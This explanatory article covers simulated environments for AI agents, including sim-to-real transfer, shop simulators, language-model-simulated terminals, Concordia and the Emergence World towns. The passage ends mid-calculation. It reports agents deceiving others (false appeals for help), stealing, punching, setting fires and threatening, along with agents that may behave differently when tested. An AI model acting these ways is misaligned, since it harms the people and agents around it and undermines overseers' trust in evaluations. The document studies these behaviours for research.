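# Simulated environments for AI agents: what they show and what agents learn in them

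## What simulated environments are and what it means for results to transfer

A simulated environment is a made-up setting that responds to an AI agent's actions as a real one might. The agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. The setting can be a fake shop, town or market, an office computer full of invented files, or an imitation of the web. Researchers use these settings to study how agents behave, test them before release and train them.

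Researchers could in principle use the real world instead of simulated environments. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain that this is often impractical because real interaction is expensive, can do harm or expose private data, and can't be repeated under the same conditions. For example, an agent learning to shop by trial and error would order many wrong items that someone would have to return.

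People usually run simulations to learn about something outside them. A developer who watches an agent behave well in a fake shop wants to know how it will behave in real ones. If the developer also trains the agent in the fake shop, they want to know which of the skills and habits it learns there will carry over. A result, skill or habit transfers when it holds outside the environment where it was observed or learned.

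### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a dimmable desk lamp with a brass finish for less than $60, and the agent has access to a fake online shop. The model receives the instruction and the text of the shop's front page. It writes an action, such as a search for "dimmable desk lamp". Ordinary software passes the search to the shop and adds the page of results to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes its next action, perhaps a click on the second lamp. This repeats until the model presses "Buy" or gives up. The agent learns about the shop only from the pages it receives.

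*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an early shop of this kind, with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions written by paid workers. It has four kinds of page (search, results, item and item detail), and the agent can only type a query or click a button. Pressing "Buy" ends the episode, and the program then computes a score between 0 and 1. It counts the requested attributes and options that the purchase matches, adds one point if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of points available. A further factor lowers the score if the product is of the wrong type.

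The lamp task has three equally weighted requirements: the lamp must be dimmable, brass and under $60. An agent that buys a dimmable desk lamp for $45 but leaves the finish on black scores two thirds.

### Sandboxes and simulations

A sandbox is a technical enclosure meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A simulation determines what the agent perceives. Either can exist without the other, but writers often use the two words interchangeably. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls its imitation stores "sandbox shops".

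An agent on an isolated computer with a real operating system and real shop software is in a sandbox, though nothing around it is simulated. If a fake lamp shop runs on a computer with an open internet connection, the agent is in a simulation without a sandbox and can email a real person. If it has good reason to think that everything around it is simulated, it may be less careful with that email than it should be. A convincing simulation therefore doesn't replace a sandbox, and it can make the lack of one more dangerous.

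### Three ways to supply the world

The most direct way to build a simulated environment is to run real software in isolation. For example, the builder might install an e-commerce package, stock it with lamps and cut the connection to the outside. Fidelity, meaning how closely an environment's responses match those of the thing it imitates, is very high for the software itself, including its odd error messages. The main drawback is the work and computing resources needed to set it up and run it. Savadikar and colleagues put WebArena, a suite of fully functional websites for testing agents, at about 60 gigabytes, compared with 600 megabytes for their own shops. The environment also lacks everything that normally surrounds the software, such as other customers, a bank that declines cards and a warehouse that runs out of stock. Testing on live shops restores these surroundings but gives the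 tester less control. Catalogues change, and a shop may show different visitors different versions of a page, so two agents tested a month apart may have faced different shops.

A programmed environment is ordinary software with stored state, written for the purpose, like the shop Yao and colleagues built. The same click always leads to the same page, and the shop resets between runs. The main expense used to be human labour, which kept such shops few and similar. Savadikar and colleagues, at Shopify and North Carolina State University, instead have coding agents browse a live shop and write an anonymous specification of it. Other agents then write a new shop from the specification. Checking programs and a model that inspects the rendered pages report defects to these agents. A shop costs about $60 and takes roughly three hours to build. Using a cheaper open-weight model cut the cost of the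 code-writing stage from nearly $50 to $8.47.

A programmed shop is limited to what its builder put in. In the ShopGym comparison, the real shops averaged 314 links between page states and the synthetic ones 188, largely because the builders left out marketing pages and links to other sites. An agent in a synthetic shop therefore can't go to the manufacturer's site to check the bulb fitting, even if it would do so in a real one.

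The remaining option is a model-simulated environment, in which a second language model receives the agent's action and a description of the shop, and writes the next page on the spot. Setting this up takes little more than the description, and the environment can respond to actions that nobody foresaw. If the agent phones the shop to ask about the lampshade, for example, the model can play a shop assistant. However, each response requires a model call, and unless the builder adds a database, there is no stored record to keep details consistent, so the lamp may cost $45 on the results page and $52 in the basket. Li and colleagues call programmed environments "symbolic" and model-simulated ones "neural". They contrast the reliability of symbolic environments with the nearly unlimited variety of neural ones, and name hybrids as a direction for future work.

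### Where a simulation can differ from reality

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that score well. Its standard description of an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes facts the agent cannot see, such as how many lamps are left. The agent receives an observation, which reveals part of the state, and chooses an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and a reward rule assigns a score.

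Robotics researchers sort the differences between a simulator and a physical robot into four categories: observation, action, transition and reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, applied the same scheme to agents built on language models. They define an agent's gap as its score on a metric in simulation minus its score on the same metric in reality. An agent that buys the right lamp in 73% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a gap of 13 percentage points, and researchers can look for the cause in those four categories.

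In the lamp shop, an observation mismatch might be a finish that the fake page states in words and the real page shows only in a photograph. An action mismatch might be that the fake shop has one "Buy" button, while the real shop has a second, similar-looking button that starts a monthly delivery of bulbs. The transition differs if payment always succeeds at once in the fake shop but sometimes times out in the real one, so that the agent has to work out whether it has already bought the lamp. Yao and colleagues' reward formula has no term for postage, delivery time or the right to return the lamp, all of which may matter to a real customer.

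Some of these mismatches matter more than others. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered 199 short tasks, in which a model must pick a software tool and fill in its arguments, in 22 ways, each with a precedent in a documented failure. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases (observation) lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or near-duplicate tools (action) mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, errors such as timeouts (transition) by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost (which the paper classes as reward) by about 40. Larger models did not reliably do better. Transition errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, by 37.7 points, and that of a Qwen3 model a quarter of its size by 29.3.

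These figures come from a stress test and do not forecast losses in ordinary use. Every transition test contained an error by design, the tasks were single requests, and the models were small apart from OpenAI's o4-mini. The low figure for observation also depends on how the category is defined. Misleading tool descriptions reach the agent as text, so they could also be classed as observation mismatches, and observation would then no longer look harmless. Liu and colleagues report a harmful observation mismatch in a study of tool use across languages, where GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Models in that study often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in Chinese where the software expected English. The four elements are a good checklist, but the size of each gap has to be measured in each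 case.

### Three things that can transfer

"Does it transfer?" can mean at least three different things, and they need different evidence.

One is the transfer of observed behaviour: an agent does something in the simulation, and the question is whether the same agent, with no further training, does it outside. Savadikar and colleagues tested this by building "twins" of three real shops and running GPT-5 on matching tasks in both. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the real shops and 72.4% on the twins, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Part of it is luck, since differences in opposite directions cancelled. Finding the returns policy succeeded in 44.4% of real runs and 66.7% of twin runs, and filtering was easier on the twins too, while long multi-step tasks were somewhat harder there. (The policy figures are all multiples of one ninth and may rest on as few as nine runs each.)

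Matched runs also ended differently in 26.8% of cases. If outcomes on a shop and its twin were independent, success rates like these would produce disagreement in about 40% of cases, so the twin's result does help predict the original's on an individual task, but much less than the averages suggest. Some caution is needed because GPT-5 was also the judge of whether each run had succeeded, and because the twins used real product data and had an extra round of visual matching, which makes them closer to the originals than the fully invented shops that the same method produces for $60.

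A trained skill transfers if an agent that gets better at something in the simulation also gets better at it outside. Yao and colleagues trained a model in their simulated shop, first on records of human shoppers and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 instructions. Its success rate was 28.7% in the simulation, 25% on Amazon and 21% on eBay. With 100 instructions, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the drop on Amazon may be due to chance.

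Comparing the trained agent with an unskilled baseline is a better test of its skill. Yao and colleagues used a simple rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result. The trained agent's success rate was 19 points higher than the rule's in the simulation, 14 points higher on eBay, and only 6 points higher on Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better at finding a suitable product from the instruction alone. The agent therefore lost most of its advantage on Amazon, even though its own success rate carried over quite well. By average score, which gives partial credit, its lead stayed large on both sites.

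An agent can also carry over a trained habit, a regular way of acting that training produces whether or not anybody wanted it. In the same experiment, reinforcement learning made the shopping agent hasty. Its average run fell from 9.4 steps to about five, and its score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9 out of 100. In the lamp example, this would mean finding a good lamp and pressing "Buy" without setting the finish to brass. The partial credit in the scoring formula may have encouraged this. The haste seems to have transferred to the real sites along with the skill, since the agent again scored lower on options than the version without reinforcement learning (47.0 against 53.7 on Amazon, and 39.5 against 52.3 on eBay).

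Habits can also transfer to situations unlike those in training. Zhou and colleagues deliberately varied a small model's training tasks with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, a technique robotics researchers call domain randomisation. No tool failed while running during training, but when tools did fail afterwards, the model lost about 27% less accuracy than one with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. Cases where the model gave up without trying again fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong attempts rose slightly, from 428 to about 460. Trying again is useful when a payment times out, but it can also lead an agent to buy the same item twice.

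### Failures that never appear

It is hard to judge how well results transfer when failures are rare, because the developer may not observe any in the simulation. Suppose a developer sends the agent through the lamp shop 300 times and it never leaks the customer's card number. The agent could still leak it occasionally, and the developer needs to estimate how often.

Let p be the unknown probability of a leak in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

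(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This rule has long been used in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of operations with no complications. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. An agent that leaks one card number in every hundred purchases would still complete 300 runs without a leak about one time in twenty, and at 100,000 purchases a day it would leak a thousand numbers. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

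The rule applies only if a failure would be noticed when it happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper in medicine, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing any conclusion from a zero. A check that covers only the final order will miss a card number that the agent typed into the search box earlier. The runs also have to be independent, and 300 repetitions of one instruction in one shop are closer to one situation tested very thoroughly than to 300 independent tests.

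Most importantly, the limit applies only to the situations that the runs represent. Suppose the simulation represents 90% of what the agent will meet in deployment, and the other 10% involves things the fake shop lacks, such as payments that time out. The clean runs give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate within the 90%, but no limit for the rest, where the agent might fail every time. The limit for deployment as a whole is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. More runs in the same shop, however many, would not bring it below 10%.

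In practice, nobody knows the 90% figure. Li and colleagues describe the measurement of fidelity as under-researched, unlike checks that an environment works correctly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for a principled account of the deployment conditions under which conclusions from simulations should be trusted, which suggests that the funders don't think one exists yet. Even a flawless copy of the shop may not be enough, because a model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently in the test than it would in the real shop.

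## Text worlds and bulletin boards that a language model improvises

In the 1980s, a bulletin board system (BBS) was a computer that people dialled into by telephone to read messages, swap files and chat in plain text. Many also offered text games, in which the player typed a command such as "open door" and the program printed a description of what happened next.

Those programs kept accounts, messages and saved games on disk. In the simplest kind of model-simulated environment, a language model imitates the same screens without an underlying program or saved files.

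In one archived chat, a user asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to play the "Underground BBS" of about 1987. ChatGPT printed a banner and a menu, and the user opened an account and looked around. ChatGPT carried some details forward. The user mentioned a love of Dire Straits in the music chat room, and "RockerGirl" brought it up in a later message. Another message announced a new game, Castle Quest, which then appeared in the list of games.

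ChatGPT made up each part of the board only when the user asked for it. The mailbox was empty until the user objected that friends had surely written, and then three messages appeared. A text file on the history of computing included smartphones and machine learning, so the user complained, and ChatGPT wrote a version that stopped in the 1980s. The games were option 6 on the first menu, then option 4, and finally option 2. In Castle Quest, a guard mocked the player's plan to fight a dragon but let the player in. The user soon called the game boring and quit, and ChatGPT stopped simulating the board and asked how else it could help. One model wrote every part on this board, unlike on a forum populated by separate agents.

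On a real bulletin board system, users can't make mail appear by insisting on it. An environment that changes to match whatever the user insists on is a poor test of how an agent copes with one that doesn't.

### A computer with no memory but the conversation

In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave published a more ambitious version of the trick. He told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the text window in which a user types commands to a computer, and to reply only with what the terminal would print. He saved jokes in a file and read them back, ran small programs, and explored an internet that ChatGPT made up as he went. There he found a chatbot and had it play a second Linux machine. Willison (2022), who linked to the post on his blog, called the results surprisingly realistic. Developers have since used computers simulated by language models to train agents.

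Degrave's code for finding the first ten prime numbers took about 30 seconds on his own computer, but ChatGPT printed the answer in about ten, which shows that no program was running. The first ten primes appear in many texts, so the model could write them down without working through the code.

Another user tried the same thing that week and got mixed results. He changed every "h" to "g" in the source code of a program that printed "ho ho", and ChatGPT correctly printed "go go". Then he made four files, a, b, c and d, containing the letters A, X, T and H, and asked for the contents of a, a, c, b, d and d, in that order. A real computer would have printed A, A, T, X, H, H. ChatGPT printed AA, CT, B, HD, HD. When he asked for the same output in alphabetical order, it correctly sorted the wrong lines, so the second answer matched its earlier mistake rather than the files.

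The conversation was the only stored state, and there were no actual files. The model writes each reply by continuing the text so far, so each time it has to work out what a file contains from everything the user has typed. This gets harder as the conversation grows, because the relevant line is further back and more commands may have changed the file since. If the model makes a mistake, later replies build on it, and there is no disk to check it against. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a long enough session the beginning drops out, and any file the user created there is lost unless a later line mentions it.

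Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, measured how often a model gets a single step right. They took 31 small text games, gave GPT-4 the complete state of a game, the player's action and usually the rules, and asked for the next state. When something should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole state right at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action (77.1% at best) than on changes that follow by themselves (49.7% at best), such as a cup filling up after the player turns on the tap. If each step has a 59.9% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is

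0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%.

This figure makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary play. A state counted as an error if any property of any object was wrong, and many actions in a game change nothing. Four of the researchers did the task themselves, on five games where GPT-4 had done badly, and got 80% right. By the same arithmetic, a human game master would have an error-free world after ten steps only 11% of the time. GPT-4 is also an old model. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning on the same games and improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 34.7% where the game state should stay the same, but by only 8.9% where it should change.

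*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, distinguishes a model that predicts one step from a simulator that can run many steps in a row while obeying the rules of its domain. Among other things, a simulator's outcomes should change when someone intervenes, and its constraints should hold throughout. ChatGPT's terminal responded properly to the change from "h" to "g", but it broke a constraint when it printed letters that the files didn't contain.

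### Concordia's game master

An obvious fix is to store the important facts in ordinary code instead of in the conversation. Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building text worlds with several agents, does this. Its designers modeled it on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*). In those games, players say what their characters try to do, and a person called the game master decides what happens. In Concordia, the players are agents, and the game master is a program that calls a language model.

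Each player has a long-term memory, which holds everything it has observed as a list of sentences. The whole list would soon be too long for the model's input, so pieces of code called components retrieve and summarise what is relevant. A simple player might have three of them, which answer the questions "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If z stands for these summaries, the player's action a is a sample from the language model's probability distribution p:

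a ~ p( · | z of the player)

The game master has a memory and components too, but its components describe the world, such as who is where and who owns what. Its language model reads those summaries together with the attempted action, and writes an event e:

e ~ p( · | z of the world, a)

The two formulas are nearly the same, but the rest of the program treats a player's sentence as an attempt and the game master's sentence as what happened. Both sentences are sampled, so the same attempt can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

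The designer of a scenario chooses some facts for the code to track, such as money, goods or votes. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these grounded variables. Everything else exists only as sentences in an agent's memory.

### One turn of bargaining

Suppose Ines wants to buy Otto's used bicycle. It is worth 60 coins to her, but she has only 50. Otto won't take less than 30. The code tracks the coins and who owns the bicycle.

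The game master picks a random order of play, and Ines goes first. It sends her only what she can perceive: she is in Otto's yard, she has 50 coins, and the bicycle is leaning against the wall. It doesn't send her Otto's minimum price. Then it asks what she does, and her model writes "Ines pays Otto 55 coins for the bicycle." The money component records that she has 50 coins, so the game master tells her that the action is invalid. It doesn't have to tell Otto that she had too little money.

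On her next turn, Ines offers 40 coins and points out rust on the chain. She can afford the offer, but no component has a record of the chain, so the language model has to decide whether it is rusty. It reasons through the situation and writes an event: "Otto bends down and sees that the chain is rusty." That sentence goes into the game master's memory, and from then on the chain is rusty. The game master sends an observation to each player who would have noticed. Otto accepts the offer on his turn. The code moves 40 coins to Otto and the bicycle to Ines, and a component that watches for a deal ends the episode.

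Ines has gained 20 coins' worth and Otto 10. If the game master had written that the chain was spotless, Otto might have held out for 50 coins, which would have reversed their gains. The code prevents players from spending money they don't have, but the rust that the language model made up can still determine how the two players divide the gains.

When part of a story needs finer detail, such as a fishing trip in a simulated village, the game master can hand that part to a second game master with a faster clock, then take back a record of what happened. Players can also take their turns at the same time, which saves a lot of waiting, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often makes the world inconsistent.

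### The 2024 contest

Concordia's designers mainly wanted to simulate people, but a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, used the library to test whether agents can cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations. Twenty-five teams entered, and Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team with more money couldn't win by using a better one. The teams supplied only the code around the model, which handled such things as memory, prompts and calculations.

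The worlds came in five families. Fruit merchants haggled over prices. Friends who preferred different pubs had to agree on one, and a pub might turn out to be closed. Workers decided whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others took the risk. The elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiated an alliance that their own villagers also had to accept. Contestants on a reality show played the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, with time to talk before each choice. Players in all five had an incentive to look after themselves, but the organisers designed the worlds so that an agent would do well only if it found and used chances for mutual gain.

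The organisers varied the mix of characters by running each scenario in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the entered agent formed the majority and characters written by the organisers were the minority, which tests whether the copies keep cooperating when outsiders join. In visitor mode, a single copy joined a majority of other characters and had to work out their customs. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months. The final evaluation used 14 other scenarios, with new places, times, numbers of players and characters. A few of the characters were not inclined to cooperate.

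A language model scored the outcomes that the game master had written, using standards specific to each scenario. The organisers then ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a chess rating system based on who beat whom. The top five and a baseline called the "rational agent" then played with one another in a final.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible in a scenario) to 1 (the best). This is hard to interpret on its own because no humans played, so nobody knows what a competent person would have scored. Only five agents did clearly better than the rational agent used as a baseline, and some did clearly worse.

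The final also changed the order of the leading agents. The winner, an agent designed to look for common ground while still pursuing its own profit, had come fourth in the main evaluation. The main evaluation's top agent, which chose among several "personalities" to counter its opponents, finished last of the six by Elo, below the baseline, although other ranking methods put it fourth. Six agents are too few to establish a general rule, but here a high rank among the organisers' characters did not guarantee a high rank among other strong agents.

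Smith and colleagues had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to need. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. The best agents outperformed the baseline most in persuasion, while the weakest stood out for failing to discourage antisocial behaviour. Few agents did well across the whole range of scenarios.

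The labels are somewhat suspect because they overlap heavily with the five families. Every family except haggling has the persuasion label, so an effect of persuasion is hard to distinguish from a difference between haggling and the other families. Only the reality show has the convention-following label, and only the pub scenarios have the coordination label.

Several participants found that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, possibly because the teams had tuned them too closely to those scenarios. If so, what the agents learned failed to transfer even within a single simulator, between worlds that shared the same five plots and the same kind of game master. Transfer to people outside the simulator is presumably harder. The choice of model also limits the findings. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text, and participants complained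 that their agents said one thing and did another. A larger or newer model might well avoid many of these failures.

### When the game master shares the players' assumptions

The players and the game master in a text world have learned from much the same writing. In the contest they even seem to have run on the same model, since Gemma 2 is the only one that Smith and colleagues name for their computations. If heartfelt speeches win over hostile villagers in that writing, the player will give such a speech and the game master will let it work. The agent will look socially skilled, but only because the speech and the villagers' response follow the same pattern in the training text. Real villagers have their own reasons for being hostile, so the speech might not persuade them.

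Vezhnevets and colleagues raised a related problem in 2023 and described it as unsolved. A language model's training data includes many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so when the model plays the game it may be repeating their descriptions of how players behave. Some researchers try to avoid this by hiding the game in a different story. The contest's reality show had the same weakness to the extent that Gemma 2 could recognize the game behind the story. The designers also worried that a model playing a member of some group may produce a stereotype of that group.

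The model may also be biased towards outcomes that make a good story. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, distinguish three reasons for building such worlds: to compare AI systems, to produce drama, and to model reality. They argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well, and that favouring a satisfying story may make the world less physically consistent. A designer who wants realism can hold the game master to hard-coded rules. But where no rule applies, the outcome still comes from a model trained on a great deal of fiction, in which a plan that a character announces usually affects the story.

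An episode from the contest shows how a language model can mistake a pleasant scene for a good result. A merchant, Maeve Parsnipvale, told a buyer that her apples had cost her two coins each, then offered them at one and a half, and later at one and a quarter. She may have been lying about her costs, but a seller who does so normally asks for more than the cost she claims. A language model's summary of the transcript praised her patience and adaptability, "culminating in a pragmatic agreement". That summary didn't count towards her score, but the scores also came from a language model, which may have had a similar bias.

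This kind of bias can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose a bold plan pays 10 coins if it works and nothing if it fails, while a cautious plan always pays 4. If the bold plan would really work one time in five, it is worth 2 coins on average, and the cautious agent is better. If the game master makes it work three times in five, it is worth 6, and the bold agent wins. Running the scenario a thousand times would make the wrong ranking look more certain. A game master that inflated the success of every plan equally would do less harm, since all scores would rise together.

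The most direct check is to keep the players the same and change the model behind the game master. Smith and colleagues report results for only one model, citing limited computing resources. Something close to this check happened by accident when the evaluation model changed partway through the contest. In a survey afterwards, participants complained that the change had disrupted their baselines. There are no figures for the effect, and the players' own model may have changed at the same time. Still, the complaints suggest that scores depended on the model in use, which is a reason to run the check properly.

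Even if two game masters agreed, they might share a bias, because different language models learn from overlapping text. In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying a scenario's details and the wording of its questions, but add that no amount of variation can replace a comparison with the real thing. For a model of human behaviour, that means measuring what people do in the same situation.

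Because a language model simulates the environment in Concordia, agents can take a wide range of actions that nobody has to program in advance. In a simulated strike, a worker can fake an illness, bribe the organiser or write to a newspaper. The first release already included a town election with a smear campaign, a quarrel over a crashed car among friends snowed in at a pub, and a psychology experiment on social exclusion.

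This range is most useful early in a line of research. Vezhnevets and colleagues accept weaker evidence from a simulation that only helps researchers decide what to study next than from one that guides decisions with real consequences. If an agent starts blackmailing the organiser in an improvised strike, the researcher has discovered this with a few model calls. The researcher can then rebuild the situation with stored records and fixed rules, and see whether the agent does it again without a game master to make the blackmail succeed.

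## Emergence World: five simulated towns that differ only in the model

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google built Smallville, a simulated town with 25 resident agents and stored records. Ordinary software tracked where everyone was, and a language model decided what the residents did and said.

Each resident ran on a loop of memory, reflection and planning. The program saved everything the resident noticed as a dated sentence. Before each decision, it scored the saved sentences and passed the highest-scoring ones to the model:

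score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency fell with each hour since the resident had last recalled the sentence. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, low for brushing one's teeth and high for a break-up. Relevance measured how close the sentence was in meaning to the current situation. The program put all three on the same scale before adding them.

The model reflected two or three times a day, when enough important things had happened. It reread recent memories, drew a few general conclusions and saved those as memories too. For example, it might conclude from several memories of a student studying that "Klaus is dedicated to his research". The model also outlined the day, then filled in the hours and minutes, and changed the plan when something unexpected happened.

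Park and colleagues gave one resident, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days Isabella invited people, they told others, and five of the twelve invited residents came at the right time. The researchers had not scripted the invitations or the visits.

Project Sid, by the start-up Altera, followed in 2024 with much larger populations in the video game Minecraft, where agents took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. The simulation ran for four hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that some behaviour appears only over much longer periods, and they ran their towns for 15 days.

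### How the towns work

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI set up five towns of ten agents each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents in one town, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran another. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same map, rules, starting resources and ten characters, so every town had a Flora and a Kade.

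Each town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The weather follows New York's, and agents can read live news and search the web. They act through more than 120 tools, or commands, such as "go to place" and "send message". Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent must go to the town hall to vote.

In Concordia, a language model decides whether an action succeeds, but in Emergence World software checks the conditions, and a database records how much money each agent has and which buildings are on fire. An agent can't gain money just by describing how it got rich. In the background, one language model still administers proposals, one writes a daily newspaper, and two review blog posts and code.

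Every agent has three memories: a dated record of events, a diary in which it sums up its experience, and a list of its relationships with the other agents. It also has energy, which falls constantly, and it dies if the energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask for credits as a gift or steal them.

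Agents can propose new rules, taxes or tools, or the removal of a resident. A proposal takes effect if 70% vote for it.

### What happened in each town

The table shows one run of each town. The crime totals and times of collapse come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*, and the rest comes from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
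| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most of any town, close to 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 | Few, mostly in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 | None |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to a constitution that started with five. Emergence AI compares their 98% approval rate to a rubber stamp, though the agents' instructions had asked them not to vote for everything.

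The voting procedure may explain part of that figure. The proposer counts as one vote, and a proposal passes automatically once six others agree. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so on a typical proposal about three agents didn't vote, and their opinions are unknown.

In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who punched back within a minute. A little over an hour later, another agent, Flora, stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules. The GPT-5-mini agents mostly kept the peace but didn't do what was needed to stay alive.

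Press reports got most of the figures right. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gave the company's totals for the four single-model towns, but wrote that the Claude agents had cast 332 votes in favour, when they had cast 332 votes in total and about 325 in favour. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributed the 683 crimes to ten Gemini agents in one paragraph and to "just one" in another. It also reported that programmers had taught some models to be violent while others picked it up, although every agent had the same tools.

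The company's blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in its paper adds up to 237. The paper also gives two figures for the number of fires Flora set, 28 in the breakdown and 56 in an appendix narrative. The broad contrast between the towns holds despite these discrepancies, but the exact figures for the mixed town are not very reliable.

### How a crime is counted, and what the rates are

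A crime is a successful use of one of three tools: punching, stealing credits or setting fire to a building. Failed attempts, threats and lies don't count. A punch counts as much as burning the library, though a fire only closes a building for four hours.

Totals also make towns that died early look more peaceful, because a dead agent can't punch anyone. A fairer measure is crimes per agent-day, where one agent alive for one day counts as one:

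Gemini: 683 / (10 × 15) = 683 / 150 ≈ 4.6

Grok: 183 / (10 × 4) = 183 / 40 ≈ 4.6

Gemini's total is nearly four times Grok's, but the rates are the same. The Grok calculation assumes that all ten agents lived for the full four days. If some died earlier, the true rate is higher. With an average life of three days, it would be 6.1. The four-day figure is also approximate, because the logs contain Grok activity on six calendar dates, and if the town lasted longer, the rate would be lower. Akkil and colleagues also report violations as a share of all actions, which doesn't depend on when agents died. By that measure, the two towns were about equally lawless, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

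The share for GPT-5-mini was 0.4%. If that figure refers to the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions in total before they died. Kade, one agent in the Claude town, took 1,826. The GPT-5-mini agents committed fewer crimes per action than Gemini's or Grok's, but their total of two is low mainly because they took so few actions.

Akkil and colleagues counted lies separately from crimes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag possible lies among all 70,489 actions in the five towns, then checked these against the database. Claude's town, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies, with 18, compared with 12 in the mixed town, 5 in Gemini's, 4 in Grok's and none in GPT-5-mini's. Nearly all the lies in Claude's town were false appeals for help. An agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the database showed that it had credits left.

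These counts need the same correction as the crime counts. The 18 Claude lies come to 0.12 per agent-day, and Grok's 4, over at most 40 agent-days, come to at least 0.10. A lie sent to five neighbours also counts five times. Akkil and colleagues trace the Claude town's 29 suspected lies to about six episodes, and they set 11 of the 29 aside because the agents were spreading false claims as part of announced experiments. The evidence doesn't show that Claude agents lie more than Grok agents, but it does show that a town with no recorded crimes can still contain a good deal of fraud. Angelo's article and the company's blog post leave this out.

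### Does safety belong to the population?

Emergence AI concludes from the mixed town that safety is "an ecosystem property" and not a fixed property of a model. Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company takes this as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, was responsible for all of this. It had seen Flora, which ran on Gemini, burn its home and the library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. The paper's definition of crime excludes the threat, so only the two thefts count as crimes.

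Kade's clean record in the Claude town is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Kade had offended there at the same rate as in the mixed town, the chance of no offences in 1,826 actions would have been

(1 − 3/4122)¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 0.26

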